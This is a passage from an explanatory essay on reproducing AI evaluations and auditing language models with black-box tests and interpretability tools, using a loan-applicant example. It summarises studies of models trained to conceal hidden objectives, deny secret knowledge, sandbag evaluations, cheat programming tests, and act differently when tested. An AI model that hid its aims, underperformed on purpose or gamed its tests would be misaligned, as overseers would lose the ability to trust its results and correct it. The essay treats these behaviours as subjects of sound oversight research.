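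None of this proves that an evaluator has softened a finding. Refusing $5 billion is, if anything, evidence of independence. But Bak-Coleman's argument is a reason to want results that do not depend on an evaluator's good character, and a second outsider could provide them by repeating the work.

In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord that set no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that in early December each agreed to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance by then. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, so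 a company could meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract.

### Checking the verdict on Astra

OpenAI's assessment of its own model's hacking abilities shows what comparing a company's result with an outsider's would involve. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level of the company's safety framework. This means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

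Suppose an outside group wants to check this rating without seeing OpenAI's tests. It builds a simulated company network, tells Astra to break in, and finds that the model succeeds in every run.

The group would then agree with OpenAI without having reproduced its tests, which in Gundersen's terms is agreement on the conclusion only. That would be good evidence, because the group would be unlikely to repeat a mistake in OpenAI's tests. But if the group had switched off the model's safeguards and nobody was defending the network, success would not show that Astra could break into many well-protected systems, which OpenAI's definition requires. Another tester who left the safeguards on might report far fewer break-ins, and both reports would be correct.

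A success is also more informative than a failure. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a test sets only a lower bound on a model's abilities, because somebody else may find a better way to use the model. If a model succeeds in 5 per cent of attempts, ten attempts will all fail 60 per cent of the time. A second tester might succeed where the first failed because of luck or better tools.

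### Why honest results can differ

A model's score often changes with how long it may reason before answering. In its *GPT-5.6 August Update*, OpenAI says it measures safety at the lowest reasoning setting, because this covers most use, and capabilities at the highest, to get what it calls an upper bound. Both choices are defensible, but a result at the highest setting is only a lower bound on what a cleverer user could achieve.

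The choices do mean that the published safety figures describe one way of using the model. Suppose it gives forbidden advice in 1 per cent of test conversations at the lowest reasoning setting and 3 per cent at the highest. An outsider who used the highest setting would report three times OpenAI's failure rate, though neither would have made a mistake. The difference could equally go the other way, since longer reasoning might make a model more careful. If Lind's bank had its model reason at length about each application, the published figure would not describe the bank's system.

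Prompts and tools also affect test results. A model that can run code and search a network will do better at hacking than one that can only describe what it would do. The Frontier Model Forum says that because there are no technical standards for such tests, assessors design and analyse their studies differently, which makes their results hard to compare. Assessors may also test different versions of a model. One who had an early checkpoint of o3 and one who had the launch candidate tested different weights, even if both called the model "o3" in their reports.

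Readers can conclude little from a disagreement between a company and an outsider until both have disclosed the model version, reasoning setting, prompts, tools, number of attempts and state of the safeguards. These details are the equivalent of the decision record in Lind's case.

### Results that a second outsider could check

| Published result | What a second outsider would need | Who could get it |
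|---|---|---|
| A released model's score on public questions | The version, prompts and settings | Anyone with an account, while the version is on offer |
| OpenAI's rating of Astra | OpenAI's tests, and the tools and access it gave the model | Groups that OpenAI admits |
| Transluce's findings on released models | OpenAI's internal tests and the models' unedited reasoning | Groups that OpenAI admits; anyone, for tests that Transluce can publish |
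| METR's findings on a training run | Checkpoints and training records | Groups that OpenAI admits |
| Something an employee told Apollo | The employee, or OpenAI's formal confirmation | Groups that OpenAI admits, if the employee will repeat it |
| The Belfer Center's counts | The public reports and the rules for classifying them | Anyone |

Only the first and last rows come close to Felten's standard of public checking. The results in the other rows may be more important, because nobody can use public questions to learn what a model did inside OpenAI before its release. But to accept those results, the reader has to trust the evaluator, and sometimes also OpenAI's confirmation of what the evaluator heard.

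Evaluators could move some results into the first row by publishing their tests, but a developer can then train its next model on the published questions and raise the score without improving the model. As a compromise, evaluators could publish half of the questions and give the rest privately to a second group. If the model did much better on the public half, the score would deserve little trust.

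A second evaluator with inside access needs to check findings made inside a company. NPR reports that METR's work on Anthropic's use of AI to speed up its own research prompted calls for new regulation, so it may matter a great deal whether another group would have reached the same view. OpenAI has admitted four groups and could ask two of them to examine the same claim separately. It gives each group a different assignment, which lets them examine more questions in a few months, but no group will know whether another would have found what it missed.

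## What studying a model's internals adds, and where it falls short

Two groups that examine the same claim separately can still miss the same fault if neither tries the inputs that trigger it. Re-running a decision won't reveal the fault either, because a faulty system repeats its mistake on the same input. Suppose the model at Marta Lind's bank treats late payments sensibly, except that it denies anyone with a late payment who also rents and has recently changed jobs. Lind fits that description. The re-run returns "deny", as it should if the bank told the truth about its system, and her auditor sees nothing wrong.

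Re-testing could expose the fault only if the sample includes enough people like Lind. An application that records thirty yes-or-no facts can be completed in more than a billion ways (2³⁰), so an auditor who tested a million different versions would cover less than 0.1 per cent of them. Most possible applications will never reach the bank, so a random sample of real ones is good evidence about typical applicants, but it is poor evidence about rare combinations of facts, or about applicants in a recession if the sample comes from a boom. Theorists have also proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model can plant some faults that no feasible amount of querying would reveal.

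### Volkswagen's cars in the laboratory and on the road

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the official American emissions test for years. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, software in the cars detected when they were being tested and turned on the full emissions controls only then. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard. A second laboratory could have repeated the official test many times and got the same result. Neither manufacturers' follow-up tests on cars already in use nor the regulator's spot checks had found a problem.

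The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, wanted to use cars sold in the United States to convince European legislators that diesel cars could be clean. It hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure the cars' emissions, and the tests revealed the discrepancy. The engineers tested three cars in the laboratory and on the road between March and May 2013 (timeline from the university's emissions centre, CAFEE, 2019). Two were Volkswagens. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as the standard allowed, and the other 5 to 20 times as much, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

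So outsiders exposed the fault by changing the test conditions, without examining the software. But their measurements did not show why the cars behaved differently on the road. The engineers submitted their report in May 2014, and Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall that December, but its staff did not admit to Californian regulators that the cars had a "defeat device" until September 2015. Somebody who could read the software might have found the reason much sooner.

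A regulator can copy the engineers' method by testing a bank's model through an ordinary customer account, on cases that the official test leaves out. Such testing is useful because language models, too, sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it, as *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) points out. The engineers knew to test cars on the road, but choosing new conditions for a language model is harder because nobody has a list of the situations in which its behaviour might change. Studying the model's internals might let an auditor find what it responds to without first guessing the input that triggers the response.

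### Four teams and a hidden aim

The best-known trial of this idea is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic. They trained a language model to exploit faults in the software that scored its answers during training, and then trained it to conceal this aim. Four teams tried to discover the aim. Three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send prompts and read the answers.

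*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of the four teams succeeded. The team that failed was the only one without the weights and data. The successful teams used several methods, including attempts to provoke odd behaviour, searches of the training data, and feature dictionaries, which translate a model's internal activity into a list of recognisable topics.

The successful teams had both the model's weights and its training data, and no team had only one of the two. The results therefore don't show how much of the success came from interpretability, the study of what happens inside models. The training data included invented documents that described the faults the model had learned to exploit, so a team could make a lot of progress by searching for suspicious passages. Four teams is also a small sample. If access had made no difference and one team was bound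 to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team that could only prompt the model.

For Lind's auditor, the experiment is at least as good an argument for demanding training records as for demanding weights.

### Prompts against internal tools

People cannot play such a game twice with the same model, because they know the answer after the first round. Later researchers therefore mostly replaced the teams with AI agents, which can start fresh hundreds of times.

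In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model gave advice suited to a woman but denied knowing the user's sex. A second, smaller model then had to guess the secret. The best black-box methods led to the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time in two of the three settings. Tools that read the model's internal activity usually improved on the plain transcript, but by less than the best black-box methods did. In the third setting, where the secret was a single word, neither kind of tool helped much when the auditor asked about the secret directly.

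In *AuditBench*, a larger comparison, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of one language model, each with one of 14 hidden habits, such as arguing against AI regulation or inventing citations, and trained them not to admit to it. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

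Using only ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The most successful tool, which used another model to generate many different prompts, raised this to 58.0 per cent. No tool that read or altered the model's internals did as well overall. One that altered the model's activity to make it more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3 per cent, partly because the altered model reported faults it did not have and the agent wasted time on them.

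The results varied with how the researchers had trained the models. In the easiest group, the models had learned their habits from documents describing those habits, and the average success rate was 46.9 per cent with internal tools and 40.2 per cent with chat alone. In the hardest group, the models had learned from examples of the behaviour and had been trained more strongly not to confess, and no tool of either kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group better resembles a commercial model that picked up a bad habit by accident.

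Internal tools did help with some models. On one that opposed AI regulation, the agent identified the habit in one of 16 runs by chatting alone, and in eight when it also had a feature dictionary. The dictionary listed features related to regulation and criticism of government, so the agent knew what to ask about. However, two of the black-box tools led it to the answer in 15 runs.

Sometimes the agent had the evidence but missed its significance. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing answers that passed only the given tests. The dictionary showed a feature for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that is now more than a year old, and a stronger model would probably miss fewer clues. The scores therefore measure what this agent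 found with the tools, not everything the tools can reveal.

Taylor and colleagues, mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, used human auditors on a harder problem, identifying models trained to perform below their ability in tests. One team prepared five models, two of which had been trained this way. After 160 hours of work, the auditors had judged only one of the five correctly. They missed one of the two and wrongly flagged the other three. After another 80 hours, in which they could also train the models further, they had two right, no better than the two or three expected from flipping a coin for each model.

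Signals from inside the models were more promising than the transcripts, but they produced false alarms, and the auditors struggled to tell when to trust them. Five models and one team are too few to estimate a success rate. Even so, the false alarms should worry a regulator, because a bank forced to withdraw a wrongly flagged model on such evidence would have good reason to complain.

### Predicting the next decision

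*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) studies a problem closer to Lind's than finding a strange habit in a chatbot. The researchers trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts. Each model followed a hidden rule that depended on one to four of the facts. An AI auditor saw ten of the model's decisions and had to predict 90 others. The researchers trained some models to state their true rule when asked for a reason, some to state a false one, and some to give no reason.

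The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, with a margin of error of about 2 points either way:

| What the auditor had besides the ten decisions | Model states its true rule | Model gives no reason | Model states a false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reason | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| A feature dictionary | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
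| Circuit tracing | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |

Relevance patching estimates how much each fact contributed to the verdict. It builds on gradients, which measure how much the model's score changes when one part of the input changes slightly. Calculating gradients requires the model's weights. Circuit tracing tries to follow the whole chain of features from input to output.

Asking the model for its reason worked best when the reason was true, but was worse than not asking when it was false, and an auditor does not know in advance which she will get. Relevance patching gave almost the same accuracy in all three columns, between 3.7 and 6.4 points better than the decisions alone. The more ambitious tools, feature dictionaries and circuit tracing, did not reliably improve accuracy. Zhong and colleagues found that the dictionary's scores were no better than chance at separating facts that the rule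 used from facts that it ignored. Several of the other unsuccessful tools mostly detected which facts were in the file, whether or not the model's decision depended on them.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any internal tool can add:

A(D, V, W) − A(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

A is the best accuracy that anyone could reach with the evidence in brackets. D stands for the ten decisions, V for the model's stated reason and W for the tool's output. I measures how much W adds to what D and V reveal about the model's decision Y on a new case X. If the model states its rule truthfully and completely, W adds nothing, so I is zero and the tool cannot help. An internal tool can therefore seem impressive in an experiment if the researchers never checked whether the auditor could have got the answer by asking the model.

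Predicting decisions is hard because the auditor has to work out every cutoff in the rule. Relevance patching did better at the simpler task of naming the facts that mattered. For models that gave no reason, it scored 78.4 out of 100, compared with 61.6 for the decisions alone, on a measure that rewards naming the right facts and penalises naming wrong ones. This would help Lind learn whether her late payment or her income had counted against her.

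The models were small, however, and the rules were far simpler than those a bank's model is likely to have learned. When the rule depended on four facts, every method predicted only about 57 to 61 per cent of decisions correctly. The auditor also could not choose which decisions to see. An auditor with a working copy of the model could change one fact at a time, as Han did with case 2270, and might gain less from studying its internals.

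### Test models and real models

Researchers know whether an auditor is right in these experiments because they planted the fault themselves, but the way they plant it can distort the result. For an early draft of their study, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of their three kinds of model only on material connected with the secret. This left such obvious traces in the models' activity that the tools for studying the models' internals were unrealistically effective. They then added ordinary conversations to the training data to correct this.

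In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined this effect more systematically by retraining 80 of the *Pando* models with a different method that did less damage to their general abilities. The more a model's abilities improved, the better one simple internal tool tended to work on it. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that some of the poor results for internal tools may come from damage to the test models. Cywiński and colleagues' experience shows that artificial training can also make the tools look too good.

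Wang and colleagues also built models with a more realistic fault, a bias in answers to medical questions. Some favoured a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, others aggressive treatment for young patients, and others a low dose for Asian patients. An AI auditor investigated 163 of these models, and a judge scored its description of the bias from 1 to 5. All three internal tools improved the scores for racial bias, but one of them lowered the average score for age bias by 0.21.

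Prompts alone worked best on models whose written reasoning cited the patient's sex, age or race as a basis for the answer. The correlation between how often a model's reasoning did this and the auditor's score was 0.79. This gives regulators a reason to read a model's reasoning before paying for a study of its internals. But an auditor who only reads will do worst with models whose reasoning always omits the factors that influence their answers.

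### Dictionaries that change with the seed

Suppose an auditor reports that a "late payment" feature inside the model pushed Lind's verdict towards denial. A second auditor should be able to reproduce that finding, because the first auditor holds the bank to the same standard.

Feature dictionaries often fail this test. A dictionary, technically a sparse autoencoder, approximates the model's internal activity h, a list of numbers, as a sum of a few features:

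h ≈ b + z₁e₁ + z₂e₂ + …

Each e is a fixed direction that stands for one feature, each z is the strength of that feature in the text, and b is a constant. For any one text, nearly all the z's are zero. Training starts from a random point, determined by a seed, and finds the directions by trial and error.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of sparse autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random seed. They matched the features in each pair one to one and counted a feature as shared if its direction and its match's had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions). Only 30 per cent of features were shared for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features in each autoencoder, and 42 per cent were shared for a smaller model with smaller autoencoders.

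Many of the unmatched features had clear meanings but appeared in only one dictionary. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up a model's activity, not a complete list of the features the model uses. If Lind's auditor found no feature for renting, a dictionary trained with another seed might contain one.

The auditors could get identical dictionaries by agreeing on a seed. Gundersen dismissed this kind of reproduction as pushing a button, and here the objection is sound. Repeating one arbitrary choice does not help to answer the general question of whether a feature belongs to the model.

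Later work makes the problem look less serious. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2, an early language model, and calculated how often each feature reappeared:

pᵢ = (number of other dictionaries with a close match for feature i) / 95

The average was about 0.75. When the researchers removed the features that recurred in nearly every dictionary, the reconstruction of the model's activity suffered much more than when they removed four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features mostly responded to superficial things such as punctuation and fragments of words. Together they covered much the same region of the model's activity in each dictionary, though each dictionary divided it differently.

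This suggests relying only on features that recur across many seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues built new dictionaries from such features and found that these dictionaries represented the model's activity about as well as ordinary ones. But GPT-2 is tiny by today's standards, and Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries, so someone would have to check this approach on a model like the bank's.

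### Several explanations of one network

Even if two auditors agreed on the features, they could disagree about how the model combines them. Suppose a bank refers an application to an officer whenever exactly one of two credit bureaus reports a late payment. A model could compute this in at least two ways. It could check that at least one bureau reports a late payment and that they do not both report one. Or it could check separately whether only the first bureau reports one and whether only the second does. Both procedures give the same result on every application, but they are different accounts of how the model reaches it.

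This rule is known in logic as "exclusive or". Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute it, small enough for them to enumerate the possible explanations. They tried the two main ways of finding one. The first looks for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour of the whole, and then interprets it. Its measure of success is the circuit error:

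error = 1 − (share of inputs on which the circuit and the whole network agree)

Many different circuits had an error of zero, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. In the second approach, researchers propose a procedure and look for it in the network. They test it by changing an intermediate step of the procedure, making the corresponding change in the network, and checking whether the outputs still match. Méloux and colleagues tried only two candidate procedures, and both passed the test perfectly, each in several places in the network.

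This result weakens the hope that interpretability will reveal the one true reason for a decision. The explanations had passed tests that involve intervening in the network, which are stricter than checking whether an explanation sounds plausible. It is unclear whether larger networks are as ambiguous, because nobody can list all the explanations of a language model.

How much the ambiguity matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues suggest accepting any explanation that predicts what the network will do or lets people control it. That may be enough for an engineer who wants to remove a fault. An appeals body has more difficulty if one expert testifies that the model relied on Lind's late payment and another, with equally good experimental support, that it relied on something that usually accompanies late payments. The appeals body could ask both experts to predict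 the model's decisions on altered files, then run the model on those files. If the experts' predictions always agreed with each other, the dispute would make no practical difference to applicants.

### How often researchers get an account at all

For most decisions, the appeals body would not yet have even one good explanation. Anthropic's researchers reported in 2025 that their method of tracing circuits in Claude gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Understanding the circuits took a person a few hours even for prompts of a few dozen words, and Lind's file with the bank's instructions would be far longer. If the same rate held for a regulator's sample of 299 decisions, about 75 would have a usable explanation. The methods have developed since then, but the *Pando* results are a reason not to assume that a traced circuit would help an auditor predict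 the next decision.

It is also hard to tell when an explanation is good enough. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that researchers have no accepted measures of whether an explanation is faithful, complete or useful, and that these methods have seen little use outside research. Some researchers have lowered their ambitions in response. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the leader of one team describes moving to tasks with testable results on today's models. Outsiders can check this work more easily, because repeating a test is easier than judging whether an explanation is illuminating.

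Lack of access also limits who can reproduce this work. The researchers in the auditing experiments mostly used open models and published their trained versions, so anyone with suitable computers can repeat the comparisons. But an outsider who doubts what Anthropic found inside Claude cannot repeat the work without access to its internals.

### What each approach offers an overseer

The legal scholar Nicholas Caputo similarly distinguishes what courts could use now from what they might use later. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), he proposes that American agencies keep a dossier on each AI system, recording its purpose, evaluations, monitoring and versions, and that courts defer to agencies that have audited their systems properly. He thinks present technology could support this basic scheme, but he considers using interpretability to check the substance of decisions more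 speculative.

The evidence supports that order for courts, but other overseers have different needs. In the table, "reproduction" covers all four checks by outsiders: re-running, repeating, second decisions and re-testing.

| Purpose | What reproduction gives | How well supported | What internal study gives | How well supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal of one decision | A re-run shows whether the declared system produced the decision from the recorded file; a second decision can show that the result is doubtful | Re-runs: well, if the record is complete and the old version still exists. Second decisions: less well, because systems share errors | An estimate of which facts moved the verdict | Fairly well for simple rules in small models; poorly for full accounts of large ones |
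| Detecting substitution | A comparison of the recorded text with the declared model's choices, token by token | Well for large changes such as heavy compression; less well for subtle ones | Fingerprints of internal activity, which need much less text | Well in tests, but they involve no understanding of the model |
| Measuring accuracy | An error rate on cases with known outcomes | Well where outcomes exist; poorly for people whom the system turned away | Ideas about which cases to test | Hardly tested |
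| Predicting behaviour in new conditions | Results for the new conditions that somebody thinks of trying | Well for those conditions, as with Volkswagen; poorly beyond them | Somewhat better predictions from a few examples | A gain of about 4 to 6 points with the best standard tool in *Pando*; nothing reliable from most others |
| Finding hidden aims | Odd behaviour that varied prompts bring out | Moderately: 58 per cent success with the best tool in *AuditBench*, far less on the hardest models | Leads that an auditor can follow up with prompts | Mixed: useful for some models, behind the best prompting tools overall, and prone to false alarms |
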